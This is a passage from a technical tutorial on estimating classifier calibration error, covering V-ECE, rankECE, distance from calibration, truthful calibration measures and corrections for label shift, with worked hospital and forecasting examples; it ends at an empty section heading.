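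Temperature scaling underestimated the miscalibration when the simulated model assumed the wrong base rate, because it has no constant term. A recalibration method that has one, such as Platt scaling, is therefore a better choice for an analyst who suspects label shift. Ferrer and Ramos argue that calibration loss is still meaningful with a poor recalibration method, since it measures the improvement a developer would get by adding that method to the model.

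### From the cost of a gap to its size

The recalibration identity does not directly give the absolute gap, because no fixed proper score has that gap as its calibration part. Berta and colleagues solve this in *V-ECE* by using a different proper score for each forecast value. For yes-or-no events, their estimator reduces to a simple average:

$$\text{V-ECE}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}s_i\,(y_i-f_i),$$

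where $s_i$ is $+1$ if the recalibration raises forecast $f_i$, $-1$ if it lowers it and 0 if it leaves it unchanged. As before, the recalibration comes from the other folds.

Among events with forecast $f$, the average of $y-f$ is $r-f$. If the recalibration moves the forecast in the right direction, the sign turns this average into $|r-f|$, the gap we want. If the direction is wrong, the result is $-|r-f|$. How far the recalibration moves the forecast doesn't matter.

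In the hospital's window of 500 patients, a perfectly calibrated model had an expected ECE of 0.029. Its expected V-ECE is zero, because $y-f$ averages zero whichever sign it receives. For the faulty model, which forecasts 0.09 for a risk of 0.07, suppose the recalibrated forecast is the observed frequency in the other four folds. That frequency is usually below 0.09 but occasionally above it by chance, so the expected V-ECE is about 0.018, slightly below the true error of 0.02. The expected ECE was 0.033.

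The same calculation can show whether a model is overconfident or underconfident. The terms where the recalibration lowers the probability of the more likely outcome add up to the model's overconfidence, and the remaining terms add up to its underconfidence. All of forecaster C's error of 0.09 would be overconfidence.

No estimator can be exactly right on average for every population, even in the simplest case. Suppose a model always forecasts 0.5 and the event's real frequency is $\theta$, so the true calibration error is $|\theta-0.5|$. The expected value of any estimate based on $n$ outcomes is a polynomial in $\theta$, because the probability of each sequence of outcomes is a product of $\theta$s and $(1-\theta)$s. No polynomial can equal $|\theta-0.5|$ for every $\theta$, because polynomials are smooth and $|\theta-0.5|$ has a corner at 0.5.

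### Why the direction is easier to find than the size

Suppose a model forecasts 0.80 for events that happen 77 per cent of the time, and an imperfect recalibration replaces 0.80 with 0.72. The recalibration moves the forecast in the right direction, so V-ECE has an expected value of 0.03, the full gap. The squared-error version measures the improvement in the Brier score, which is $0.03^2-0.05^2=-0.0016$. The true squared gap is 0.0009, but the estimate is negative because the recalibration overshot and left the forecast farther from 0.77 than it was before.

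For the absolute gap, only a move in the wrong direction lowers the expected estimate, and it does so by twice the gap. If the gap is small, recalibration can easily move the forecast the wrong way, but this lowers the estimate only slightly. If the gap is large, the right direction is easier to find. For squared error, any difference between the recalibrated forecast and the real frequency lowers the estimate, even if the direction is right.

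### The test with known answers

To compare estimators, Berta and colleagues needed data with realistic miscalibration and a known true error. Kängsepp and colleagues had earlier built "pseudo-real" data for the same purpose. Berta and colleagues started with 22 binary data sets from CalArena, on subjects such as bank marketing, electricity prices and phishing websites, and eight models for each, for a total of 176 classifiers. Each data set had at least 8,000 events for constructing the ground truth and a separate test set of about 950 to 9,600 events.

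For each classifier, the researchers trained another model, TabICLv2, to predict the real outcomes from the classifier's forecasts alone, and treated its predictions as the true frequencies. If TabICLv2 predicted 0.74 for events with a forecast of 0.80, they randomly redrew the outcome of each such event in the test set, with a 0.74 probability that the event happened. The true calibration error was then known exactly, and its median was 0.012. They drew new outcomes three times for each classifier, making 528 tests.

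Berta and colleagues compared 17 estimators. Six were existing measures, including ordinary ECE, its debiased version, a smoothed version and a kernel estimator, which averages the outcomes of events with nearby forecasts. Three used the recalibration identity but fitted and scored the recalibration on the same events. The other eight were versions of V-ECE with different recalibration methods. The default version fits a temperature and then uses decision trees to correct what the temperature misses. They chose it using the original outcomes. Every version's estimate is, on average, no higher than the true error, so they could prefer the version whose estimates tended to be highest without knowing that error.

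The table shows eight of the estimators, with figures from the paper's appendix. "Total error" is the sum of an estimator's errors as a percentage of the sum of the true values. "Ratio" is the median of the estimate divided by the true value.

| Estimator | Absolute gap: total error | Ratio | Estimates above truth | Squared gap: total error | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V-ECE with beta calibration | 22% | 0.84 | 24% | 38% | 0.48 |
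| V-ECE, default | 22% | 0.84 | 27% | 25% | 0.48 |
| V-ECE with 15 equal-mass bins | 39% | 0.48 | 6% | 53% | 0.00 |
| ECE, 15 equal-mass bins | 28% | 1.21 | 75% | 38% | 1.39 |
| ECE, 15 equal-width bins | 34% | 1.33 | 88% | 77% | 2.54 |
| Debiased ECE | – | – | – | 25% | 0.97 |
| Isotonic regression, fitted and scored on the same events | 76% | 1.97 | 98% | 135% | 4.31 |
| Kernel estimator | 88% | 2.20 | 97% | 289% | 7.05 |

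The paper's main text and appendix give somewhat different figures, but in both, most estimators fitted on the evaluation data usually overestimate the absolute gap and the cross-validated ones usually underestimate it. In the main text, most estimators fitted on the evaluation data were too high in 69 to 98 per cent of tests, and the cross-validated ones were too high in 13 to 34 per cent. The appendix gives 72 to 98 per cent for those fitted on the evaluation data, with one exception at 41 per cent, and 6 to 27 per cent for the cross-validated ones.

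Ordinary ECE with equal-mass bins did nearly as well as the best estimators of the absolute gap, and the main text reports no significant difference between it and the default V-ECE. ECE tends to overestimate the true error and V-ECE tends to underestimate it, so it is useful to report both. If the true error were 0.012, ECE would typically be about 0.015 and V-ECE about 0.010, though the true error is not guaranteed to lie between them. V-ECE with beta calibration was slightly more accurate than the default for the absolute gap and is several hundred times faster to compute.

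V-ECE recovered much less of the squared gap. The default version's median ratio was 0.37 in the main text and 0.48 in the appendix. Squaring explains only part of this drop, since 0.84 squared is about 0.71. The versions of V-ECE and the debiased ECE can give negative estimates, which Berta and colleagues replaced with zero. For the default version, they did this in 83 of the 528 tests for the absolute gap and 189 for the squared gap. Replacing a negative estimate with zero always brings it closer to the truth, but the average is then no longer guaranteed to be a lower bound. The debiased ECE had a ratio of 0.97 for the squared gap. According to the main text, V-ECE was significantly more accurate than the debiased ECE for that gap, but the appendix shows no significant difference.

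An estimator that is usually too high can still be good at comparing models. Berta and colleagues ranked the eight models for each data set by estimated absolute gap and compared this with the true ranking. The average correlation was 0.79 for ECE with equal-width bins and 0.66 for the default V-ECE. If ECE overestimates the calibration error of all eight models by similar amounts, their ranking doesn't change. That helps when comparing models on the same test set, but not when comparing monitoring windows of different lengths.

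The results depend partly on TabICLv2. Berta and colleagues note that its predictions contain noise, which may make the artificial frequencies more irregular than real ones and harder for every estimator to recover. Its patterns of miscalibration may also differ from those of other kinds of models and data. Many of the classifiers were well calibrated, so the results mainly concern small errors, where all the estimators are least accurate. V-ECE's estimates came closer to the truth when the true error was larger, so a model's calibration error may be easier to estimate after a large shift.

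### Comparing neighbouring forecasts

Chatterjee and Barber proposed another estimator, *rankECE*, in September 2026. It was not among the 17, and it estimates the squared gap, not the absolute one. The analyst sorts the events by forecast, subtracts each forecast from its outcome, multiplies each difference by the next one in the list and adds up the products:

$$\text{rankECE}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n-1}(y_i-f_i)(y_{i+1}-f_{i+1}),\qquad f_1\le f_2\le\dots\le f_n.$$

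If two events have almost the same forecast, both differences average about $r-f$. Their chance variations are independent, so the product averages about $(r-f)^2$. Squaring a single difference instead would add the variance of its outcome to that average.

For the ten forecasts scored by hand near the beginning, the differences, in order, are −0.1, −0.1, −0.2, 0.7, −0.4, 0.4, −0.7, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1. The nine products of neighboring differences add up to −0.94, and dividing by ten gives a rankECE of −0.094. A negative result gives no sign of miscalibration, but with ten events chance alone typically moves rankECE about 0.05 from zero.

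The method works better on the earlier model that swapped its forecasts of 0.62 and 0.78 between two groups of events, so that its errors cancelled when a single bin held both groups. In a large sample, almost all neighbouring pairs come from the same group, so rankECE is close to $0.16^2=0.0256$, the correct squared gap.

Chatterjee and Barber prove that, for any population, the expected value of rankECE lies between zero and the true squared gap. How far it can fall below the true value depends on how much the gap between frequency and forecast rises and falls across the forecast scale. If events with higher forecasts always happen at least as often as events with lower forecasts, the shortfall is at most $3/n$ for $n$ events, or 0.0006 for 5,000. Without such an assumption, the shortfall can be much larger, as in the world where each forecast value had its own coin toss.

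They also compare rankECE with binning in an example where the real frequency alternates between 0.2 above the forecast and 0.2 below it for 25 full cycles. The true squared gap is 0.04. With ten bins, most of the errors cancel, so the binned value is at most 0.016, even with unlimited data. With 5,000 events, the expected value of rankECE is at least 0.035.

In their simulations, rankECE was on average closer to the true squared gap than binned estimates that used four rules for choosing the number of bins. Using ten bins failed when the frequency curve had many swings, and using one bin for every 20 events gave estimates that stayed too high as the sample grew. Chatterjee and Barber found a similar advantage for four language models that classified Amazon reviews as positive or negative, using samples of 100 to 10,000 reviews. The true error for these models was unknown, so they used a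 debiased binned estimate from 50,000 reviews as the reference.

These comparisons favour rankECE in two ways. The competing binned estimates were not debiased, although debiasing would remove much of the overestimation caused by using too many bins. The results are also averages over 100 samples, so they show bias but not how far a single estimate is likely to be from the true value.

A single rankECE estimate can be very noisy. For a calibrated model with forecasts near 0.07, it typically differs from zero by about 0.0029 in a window of 500 patients, compared with about 0.0006 for the debiased estimate with ten equal-mass bins. The hospital's faulty model has a true squared gap of 0.0004. Detecting it reliably would take well over 100,000 patients with rankECE, but a few thousand would be enough with the debiased estimate. Binning does not hide this model's error, because the error is the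 same for every patient and so cannot cancel within a bin.

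## A forecaster who improves the score by misreporting

Calibration error has two more defects, which better estimation does not fix. It can jump when the forecasts barely change, and a forecaster who knows the true probabilities can often lower the error by reporting different ones.

### A small change in the forecasts

An earlier example had two equally common kinds of event, one that always happens and one that never does. A forecaster who says 0.501 for the first kind and 0.499 for the second has a true calibration error of 0.499. Saying 0.5 for both lowers this error to 0, even though every forecast is now further from the truth. Cross-entropy rises slightly, from 0.691 to 0.693.

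Splitting the cross-entropy into calibration and refinement parts explains the jump. When both kinds of event get 0.5, the forecasts don't separate them, and the whole loss is refinement. At 0.501 and 0.499 the forecasts separate them perfectly, so the refinement part is zero and the calibration part is 0.691. The calibration part rises by almost as much as the refinement part falls, so their sum hardly changes. Any measure that groups events by their exact forecasts can jump like this, including the calibration part of a proper score.

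Rounding can have the same effect. Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.62 to each event in one group, where 78 per cent happen, and 0.58 to each event in another group of the same size, where 42 per cent happen. Its true calibration error is 0.16. Rounding both forecasts to 0.6 lowers the error to zero, because 60 per cent of all the events happen. But the forecasts no longer distinguish between the two groups, so cross-entropy rises from 0.659 to 0.673.

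It is debatable whether the jump is a mistake. *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability*, a survey, argues that changing a forecast from 60 to 59.999 per cent should not cause a large swing in a calibration measure. But it also credits the true calibration error with preserving the guarantee that calibration gives decision makers. A user who acts only on forecasts above 0.7 would ignore all the events forecast at 0.501, even though they are certain to happen. The error of 0.499 reflects information in the forecasts that users miss if they take them at face value, and that would be absent if the forecaster always said 0.5.

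### Distance to the nearest calibrated forecaster

Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2022), in *A Unifying Theory of Distance from Calibration*, propose a measure that cannot jump. They ask how far the forecasts would have to move to become calibrated:

$$d(f)=\min_{g\ \text{calibrated}}\ \mathbb{E}\,|f-g|.$$

For the forecaster who says 0.501 and 0.499, the nearest calibrated forecaster always says 0.5, so the distance is 0.001. The distance is never larger than the true calibration error. Replacing each forecast with how often the event actually happens when that forecast is made gives one calibrated forecaster, and the average change is the true calibration error. The nearest calibrated forecaster is at least as close as this one.

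However, nobody can calculate this distance from forecasts and outcomes alone. An example adapted from Błasiok and colleagues' proof shows why. Two hospitals use the same model on four kinds of patient.

| Kind of patient | Share of patients | Forecast | Real risk, first hospital | Real risk, second hospital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0.6 | 0 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 40% | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 40% | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
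| 4 | 10% | 0.4 | 1 | 0.6 |

In both hospitals, the event happens to 40 per cent of the patients with forecast 0.6 and 60 per cent of those with forecast 0.4, so the true calibration error is 0.2. In the first hospital, swapping the forecasts for kinds 1 and 4 calibrates the model and moves a fifth of the forecasts by 0.2, for a distance of 0.04. In the second hospital, the smallest change that calibrates the model is to forecast 0.5 for everyone, for a distance of 0.10. Someone who sees only forecasts and outcomes cannot tell the two hospitals apart.

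Błasiok and colleagues therefore define a *lower distance* $\underline d$ and an *upper distance* $\overline d$, the smallest and largest distances compatible with the forecasts and outcomes. They prove that

$$\underline d\;\le\; d\;\le\;\overline d\;\le\;4\sqrt{\underline d}.$$

The square root is unavoidable for any measure that uses only forecasts and outcomes, although a better constant might be possible.

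The lower distance is closely related to an older measure, the *smooth calibration error*:

$$\text{smCE}=\max_{w}\ \mathbb{E}\big[w(f)\,(Y-f)\big].$$

Here $w$ is any function of the forecast that stays between −1 and 1 and has a slope of at most 1. Without the slope limit, the best choice would be $+1$ wherever events happen more often than forecast and $-1$ wherever they happen less often, and the result would be the true calibration error. The limit forces neighbouring forecasts to have similar weights, so opposite errors at nearby forecasts largely cancel. Błasiok and colleagues show that smCE is between half and twice the lower distance, and that a computer can calculate it efficiently.

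For the forecasts 0.501 and 0.499, the weights can differ by at most 0.002, and smCE is 0.0005. In both hospitals, smCE is 0.02. For the overconfident forecasters C and D, whose forecasts lie near opposite ends of the scale, smCE is 0.044 and 0.049, about half their true calibration errors. The two measures disagree strongly only when nearby forecasts have errors in opposite directions.

For analysts who want to keep using bins, Błasiok and colleagues recommend shifting all the bin boundaries by a random amount and adding the average bin width to ECE. In an unlimited population, the sum is an upper bound on the distance from calibration. With ten equal-width bins, the sum cannot fall below 0.1, so the bound is loose for a model whose errors are a few percentage points. Equal-mass bins give a tighter bound when forecasts are clustered. For a hospital whose forecasts run from 0.01 to 0.21,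 ten such bins would add only about 0.02.

### Honest forecasts with a worse ECE

ECE's second defect is that a forecaster can improve the expected score by misreporting, because the noise in a finite sample depends on how the forecasts spread across the bins. *Truthfulness of Calibration Measures* (Haghtalab, Qiao and colleagues, 2024) defines a measure as *truthful* if a forecaster who knows the true probabilities gets the best expected score by reporting them. ECE is therefore not truthful, whereas proper scores are truthful by definition.

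Suppose 500 events have true probabilities drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. With ten equal-width bins, a forecaster who reports those probabilities honestly has an expected ECE of 0.044, entirely because of sampling noise. A forecaster who knows the probabilities but always says 0.5 puts every event into one bin, which lowers the expected ECE to 0.018. Even always saying 0.51, which is miscalibrated, gives only 0.020. Cross-entropy is correctly better for the honest forecaster, at 0.50 compared with 0.69 for always saying 0.5.

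Hartline, Hu and Wu (2025) show in *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* that replacing every forecast with the average of all the forecasts never raises ECE or any of the continuous measures above, whatever the outcomes. ECE doesn't rise because, with every forecast in one bin, those that were too high offset those that were too low.

A forecaster who sees each outcome before making the next forecast can improve the score further. *Truthful Calibration Measures for Sequential Prediction* (Gokul, Hartline and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with three equal blocks of events. The first block consists of fair coin tosses, none of the events in the second happen, and all of those in the third do. The forecaster knows this in advance.

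An honest forecaster predicts 300 events, giving a probability of 0.5 for the first 100, 0 for the next 100 and 1 for the last 100. The forecasts of 0 and 1 have no error. For the forecasts of 0.5, the observed frequency differs from 0.5 by about 0.04 on average. These are a third of all forecasts, so the expected ECE is about 0.013. For $T$ events split the same way, it is about $0.23/\sqrt{T}$.

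A strategic forecaster also says 0.5 during the coin tosses and then looks at the results. If 56 of the hundred came up 1, the forecaster says 0.5 for twelve of the events in the second block that are certain not to happen. The forecaster has then said 0.5 for 112 events, and half of them, 56, happened. If too few tosses came up 1, the forecaster uses events from the third block instead. Either way, ECE is exactly zero. On average the forecaster misreports about eight certain events, which raises cross-entropy from 0.231 to 0.249.

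Misreporting can also improve a forecaster's smooth calibration error and distance from calibration. Haghtalab and colleagues use a version in which each coin toss is followed by one outcome certain to be 0 and another certain to be 1, so the forecaster can correct every imbalance immediately. The strategic forecaster again gets a perfect score on both measures, while the honest one does not. They also show that misreporting can help when no outcome is certain. For any long enough sequence of independent events whose probabilities stay away from 0 and 1, some strategy achieves a much lower smooth calibration error than honest forecasting does.

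### A calibration measure that rewards honesty

Hartline, Hu and Wu found a measure that removes the incentive to misreport when the outcomes are independent and the forecaster makes all the forecasts before seeing any outcomes. They call it the *averaged two-bin calibration error* (ATB). To compute it, the analyst picks a threshold between 0 and 1 that splits the forecasts into two bins, adds up the differences $f_i-y_i$ in each bin, and squares each sum. The analyst then adds the two squares, divides by $n^2$, and averages the result over all thresholds.

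To see why honesty is optimal, let $p_i$ be the true probability of event $i$ and consider one bin $B$. The outcomes are independent, so their variances add:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\Big(\sum_{i\in B}(f_i-y_i)\Big)^2\Big]=\Big(\sum_{i\in B}(f_i-p_i)\Big)^2+\sum_{i\in B}p_i(1-p_i).$$

The last term is noise. Its total over both bins is the same wherever the threshold falls and whatever the forecaster reports, so moving events between bins cannot reduce it. The other term is zero for honest forecasts and never negative, so misreporting cannot lower the expected score.

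The usual squared binned error lacks this property because it divides each bin's squared sum by the number of events in the bin. Each bin then adds a similar amount of noise, so a forecaster can improve the score by using fewer bins.

In the example with 500 events, honest forecasts have an expected ATB of 0.00033, compared with 0.00050 for always forecasting 0.5, so honest reporting now gets the better score. ATB is also continuous. When the forecasts are 0.501 and 0.499, the threshold rarely falls between them, so ATB is only 0.00025 in a large sample.

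Hartline and colleagues prove that the same argument works for any number of bins and any rule for forming them, as long as the rule does not use the outcomes. Equal-mass bins with ties broken at random meet this condition, but the monotone sweep does not, because it uses the observed frequencies to choose the number of bins. Since equal-mass bins all hold the same number of events, dividing by bin size does not change the ranking, so the ordinary binned error is truthful as long as the gaps are squared. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Truthful Calibration Errors for Multi-Class Prediction*, extend the argument from yes-or-no forecasts to forecasts over many classes. For a model's top guess, they have to add a small penalty, the error rate divided by the number of cases, because a forecaster could otherwise gain by changing which label comes top.

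These measures are truthful partly because they also reward accuracy. For a calibrated forecaster, the expected score is the expected Brier score divided by the number of events. In the example above, 0.00033 and 0.00050 are Brier scores of 0.167 and 0.25 divided by 500. The score still tends to zero for every calibrated forecaster as the number of events grows, but on any finite sample it ranks calibrated forecasters by how informative their forecasts are.

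This helps to explain an experiment by Lu and colleagues. They saved versions of a small image network at many points during 40 training runs on CIFAR-100, applied temperature scaling and tested each version on 5,000 pictures. With the usual top-guess ECE, changing from 5 bins to 2,000 could reverse whether the more accurate versions appeared better or worse calibrated. With 2,000 bins, however, each bin holds only two or three pictures on average, so noise must account for much of the ECE. On the truthful measures, the more accurate versions had lower errors whatever the number of bins. That stability is useful for choosing a model, but a proper score would provide it too, and it doesn't help someone who wants to assess calibration separately from accuracy. Lu and colleagues limit their guarantee about rankings to models that are already close to calibrated.

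### Why sequences are harder

ATB does not stop the strategic forecaster in the three-block example, because the differences behind the forecasts of 0.5 add up to exactly zero, which makes ATB zero. Gokul and colleagues prove that no measure can be exactly truthful for sequential forecasts if it also tends to zero for every calibrated forecaster and stays above zero for every miscalibrated one.

Their simplest argument assumes that the order of the forecasts does not affect the score. Suppose $n$ fair coin tosses come before $n$ events that are certain to happen. With probability $2^{-n}$, every toss comes up 0. An honest forecaster then has a record of $n$ forecasts of 0.5 for events that did not happen, followed by $n$ forecasts of 1 for events that did. If the forecaster instead kept saying 0.5, exactly half of the events in the record would have happened, matching the forecasts. For large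 $n$, a measure that separates calibrated from miscalibrated forecasters must give this second record the better score. Misreporting only on this history therefore improves the expected score. The full proof drops the assumption about order by changing the record one forecast at a time.

Such histories are extremely rare, so the gain can be tiny. Gokul and colleagues construct a measure under which the honest forecaster's expected score is the lowest possible expected score times a factor that approaches 1 almost exponentially fast. They start from smooth calibration error, subtract an allowance for sampling noise and add a small amount of squared error. Haghtalab and colleagues had earlier kept the honest forecaster's expected score within a constant factor of the best possible by scoring a random subset of the forecasts. Because the forecaster doesn't know which past errors will count,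 the forecaster can't balance those errors precisely.

### How much this matters for real models

Chidambaram, McSwiggen and colleagues (2024), in *How Flawed Is ECE?*, tested whether the first defect affects real classifiers. They defined a continuous variant, *logit-smoothed ECE*, which adds random noise to each forecast's logit, converts the result back to a probability and measures the true calibration error of these noisy forecasts. The noise blurs together nearly equal forecasts. On data like the two-kinds example, binned ECE swung between about 0 and 0.5 as they varied the number of bins from 1 to 100, while the smoothed version stayed near zero unless the noise was very large.

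The two measures gave nearly the same results on real images. Chidambaram and colleagues tested three trained networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and a wider range of designs on ImageNet, again with up to 100 bins. Binned ECE changed little with the number of bins on the CIFAR data, and the same network remained the best calibrated. Chidambaram and colleagues describe the evaluation as far from comprehensive.

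Their theory suggests why this problem is rare. If there are only finitely many possible inputs, the true calibration error can jump only where two inputs share exactly the same forecast, and almost no forecasters have such ties. With continuous inputs it can jump without ties, but in their example the jump requires nudging each forecast slightly up or down according to a hidden feature that reveals the outcome. Ordinary training is unlikely to store information in the last digits of a forecast. If it did, the experiment might not detect it, because bins and smoothing both average over neighbouring forecasts. The close match therefore shows that binned ECE is stable on these networks, but it doesn't show that binned ECE equals their true calibration error.

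Ties are common when people forecast in multiples of 0.1 or software rounds its output. Small changes in rounding can then merge or split groups of events, or push a whole group across a bin boundary. An analyst can check for this by shifting the boundaries slightly and recalculating ECE, or by also computing smCE.

Chidambaram and colleagues did not study incentives, and stability under small changes does not protect against a deliberate misreport. If a network is trained on cross-entropy and then measured once with ECE, the ECE result cannot influence its forecasts. But if a developer uses ECE to choose between models or recalibration methods, the choice can favour one that does well on ECE and poorly on other scores, even if nobody intends to cheat. Histogram binning, for example, came first on ECE and last on the Brier score in CalArena.

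Suppose a hospital pays a software supplier more for a lower ECE, measured on 500 patients with ten equal-width bins. The supplier's calibrated model gives forecasts from 0.01 to 0.21 and has an expected ECE of about 0.015. The supplier could lower this to 0.009 by forecasting the base rate of 0.07 for every patient, but the hospital would then no longer know which patients were at high risk. With ten equal-mass bins and ties broken at random, the same change would raise the expected ECE from 0.026 to 0.029.

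## One forecaster under four changes in the world

A shift can damage a model's forecasts in several ways, and accuracy, cross-entropy and calibration error each miss some of them. This section starts with forecaster B from the earlier comparison. B gives a probability of 0.9 to half of all events and 0.1 to the other half, and is right 90 per cent of the time, so its cross-entropy is 0.325 and its calibration error is 0. B keeps the same method through the first three changes. The fourth uses a forecaster whose probabilities are closer to 0.5. The number of events is again unlimited.

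### The four changes calculated

**Harder cases.** Suppose 40 per cent of events become coin tosses, and B rightly says 0.5 for them. B still gets 90 per cent of the other events right, so its accuracy is $0.6(0.9)+0.4(0.5)=0.74$. Its cross-entropy is

$$0.6(0.325)+0.4(0.693)=0.472.$$

Every forecast still matches the frequency behind it, so the calibration error stays at 0.

**Concept shift.** The link between inputs and outcomes weakens. Events that B puts at 0.9 now happen 70 per cent of the time, and those at 0.1 happen 30 per cent of the time. Each forecast is off by 0.2, and the cross-entropy is

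$$-0.7\ln 0.9-0.3\ln 0.1=0.765.$$

B would now do better by always saying 0.5, which scores 0.693.

**Label shift.** The base rate falls from 50 to 20 per cent, but B recognises each kind of event as well as before. It gives 0.9 to 90 per cent of the events that happen and to 10 per cent of those that don't. The share of all events with a forecast of 0.9 is therefore $0.2(0.9)+0.8(0.1)=0.26$, and of these a fraction $0.18/0.26=0.692$ happen. Among the 74 per cent with a forecast of 0.1, only $0.02/0.74=0.027$ happen. The calibration error is

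$$0.26(0.9-0.692)+0.74(0.1-0.027)=0.108.$$

**An underconfident forecaster.** This forecaster gives probabilities of 0.8 or 0.2 and is right 90 per cent of the time. Its calibration error is 0.1 and its cross-entropy is $-0.9\ln 0.8-0.1\ln 0.2=0.362$. Then the world becomes less predictable, and the forecaster is right only 80 per cent of the time. Its calibration error falls to 0, but its cross-entropy rises to 0.500.

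The table adds the AUC and the two parts of cross-entropy, calculated as for the four forecasters.

| Situation | Accuracy | AUC | Cross-entropy | Calibration error | Calibration part | Refinement part |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B at the start | 90% | 0.90 | 0.325 | 0 | 0 | 0.325 |
| Harder cases | 74% | 0.84 | 0.472 | 0 | 0 | 0.472 |
| Concept shift | 70% | 0.70 | 0.765 | 0.200 | 0.154 | 0.611 |
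| Label shift | 90% | 0.90 | 0.325 | 0.108 | 0.073 | 0.252 |
| Underconfident, before | 90% | 0.90 | 0.362 | 0.100 | 0.037 | 0.325 |
| Underconfident, after | 80% | 0.80 | 0.500 | 0 | 0 | 0.500 |

Harder cases reduce accuracy almost as much as concept shift does, but they leave B's forecasts trustworthy, whereas concept shift makes them misleading. The underconfident forecaster's calibration error falls only because events have become as unpredictable as its forecasts always implied. Someone who monitored only ECE would report an improvement even though cross-entropy rose by 38 per cent.

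### Why cross-entropy missed the label shift

Let $L_1$ be a forecaster's average loss on events that happen, $L_0$ its average loss on those that don't, and $\pi$ the base rate. Then

$$\text{CE}=\pi L_1+(1-\pi)L_0.$$

Label shift changes the base rate $\pi$ but not $L_1$ or $L_0$. For B, both are 0.325, so its cross-entropy is 0.325 at every base rate.

Most models lack this symmetry, so their cross-entropy changes with the base rate even if their forecasts are no better or worse at telling events from non-events. The earlier hospital model forecasts 0.07 for every patient, so its loss is 2.66 for a patient who returns and 0.07 for one who doesn't. If the base rate falls from 0.07 to 0.05, its cross-entropy drops from 0.254 to 0.202, a 20 per cent improvement, even though the model is no longer calibrated. A raw comparison of cross-entropy between two periods mixes the quality of the forecasts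 with the difficulty of each period, and almost any forecaster gets a low cross-entropy when events are rare.

Accuracy has the same weakness. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (Flores, Smith and colleagues, 2025) warns that comparing accuracy between samples with different base rates is generally not meaningful. B's 90 per cent accuracy was far better than guessing when half of all events happened, but at a base rate of 20 per cent it would be only 10 percentage points better than always saying no.

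B's guesses have a confidence of 0.9 and are still right 90 per cent of the time, so top-guess ECE would miss this label shift, just as it missed the earlier disease model's errors.

### Correcting forecasts for a new base rate

Under label shift, an analyst who knows the new base rate can repair the forecasts without seeing a single new outcome. Tasche (2025), in *Recalibrating Binary Probabilistic Classifiers*, gives the formula, which follows from Bayes' rule. If the base rate moves from $p$ to $q$, a forecast $f$ becomes

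$$f'=\frac{\frac{q}{p}f}{\frac{q}{p}f+\frac{1-q}{1-p}(1-f)}.$$

This correction multiplies the odds of every forecast by the same factor. When the base rate falls from 0.5 to 0.2, its odds fall from 1 to 0.25, so the correction divides the odds of B's forecasts by four. The forecast of 0.9 has odds of 9, which become 2.25, a probability of 0.692. The forecast of 0.1 becomes 0.027. These are the frequencies calculated above, and the correction cuts B's cross-entropy from 0.325 to 0.252. On the logit scale, it is Platt scaling with $a=1$ and $b=\ln\frac14=-1.39$.

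Even a model that gave the exact probability for every input in the old population would need this correction. *Distribution-free uncertainty quantification for classification under label shift* (2021) gives an example in which the base rate rises from 0.5 to 0.8 and the best possible classifier for the old population is miscalibrated in the new one.

Lenders often use the formula because they can estimate how many borrowers will default long before they know which ones. But Tasche points out that matching the new base rate doesn't settle how to change the individual forecasts. After the label shift, B's average forecast is 0.308 and needs to fall to 0.20. Applying Bayes' rule gives that average and a cross-entropy of 0.252. Multiplying both forecasts by 0.65 gives the same average with a cross-entropy of 0.270, and so does forecasting 0.20 every time, with a cross-entropy of 0.500. The choice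 of method depends on the kind of shift. When the base rate rises, multiplying can also push high forecasts above 1.

### Normalised cross-entropy

To make periods with different base rates more comparable, analysts use the ratio already worked out for the ten hand-scored forecasts, the cross-entropy divided by that of a forecaster who always states the base rate:

$$\text{NCE}=\frac{\text{CE}}{-\pi\ln\pi-(1-\pi)\ln(1-\pi)}.$$

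Here $\pi$ has to be the base rate of the same period as the forecasts. The denominator fell from 0.693 to 0.500 when the share of events that happened fell from a half to a fifth.

| | Cross-entropy | Normalised |
|---|---|---|
| B before the label shift | 0.325 | 0.469 |
| B after the label shift | 0.325 | 0.650 |
| B after the label shift, corrected | 0.252 | 0.504 |

The hospital model's raw score improved by 20 per cent, but its normalised score worsened from 1.00 to 1.02. A calibrated forecaster cannot have a normalised score above 1, because the calibration part of its raw score is zero and the refinement part is at most the entropy of the base rate. Ferrer and Ramos therefore advise anyone with a normalised score above 1 to recalibrate the model or replace it with the base rate. After the concept shift, B's normalised score is 1.10, and recalibration would lower it to 0.88.

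Advertising companies call the same ratio *normalised entropy* and use the share of adverts that people click on as the base rate. *Memento* (2026), a paper on advert recommendation at Meta, trains models on about 50 billion examples and scores them by this ratio on the next billion or so. It cites *Practical Lessons from Predicting Clicks on Ads at Facebook* (2014) for the measure. *Kunlun* (2026) prefers the ratio to AUC because advertising systems feed the predicted probabilities directly into auctions and budgets, where miscalibration costs money.

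*Kunlun* also describes the ratio as insensitive to the data and suitable for comparing data sets with different click rates, which is only partly true. Even with corrected forecasts, the label shift raises B's score from 0.469 to 0.504, although B separates the two kinds of event exactly as well as before. At a base rate of 1 per cent, the corrected score would be 0.69 and the uncorrected one 5.8. The benchmark also has an advantage over the model because it uses a base rate that nobody knew for certain until the period ended.

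To compare the two periods more closely under label shift, an analyst can correct the forecasts in both to the same base rate $\pi$, compute $L_1$ and $L_0$ separately, and combine them using that $\pi$. With $\pi=0.5$, B gets 0.325 both times, so it has lost none of its ability to tell events apart. Flores and colleagues extend this idea to a hospital that doesn't know its future base rate but can put limits on it. Their score averages performance over the range between the limits, giving equal weight to equal intervals of log-odds. If the limits are one in a hundred and one in ten thousand, about half the weight falls on each side of one in a thousand. Ordinary cross-entropy can be read as a similar average over every possible base rate, a range they consider too wide for clinical use.

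They applied this to forecasts of death in intensive care. A difference in accuracy between African American and white patients came entirely from different death rates, and at equal death rates the model did consistently worse for African American patients. In a separate analysis, the model was better at separating patients who died from those who survived among African American patients than among white patients. But its forecasts were badly miscalibrated for African American patients and showed almost no miscalibration for white patients. Flores and colleagues had too few African American patients to generalise from this, so the example mainly shows that one can measure poor separation and miscalibration on the same scale.

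### The same fall in the base rate from another cause

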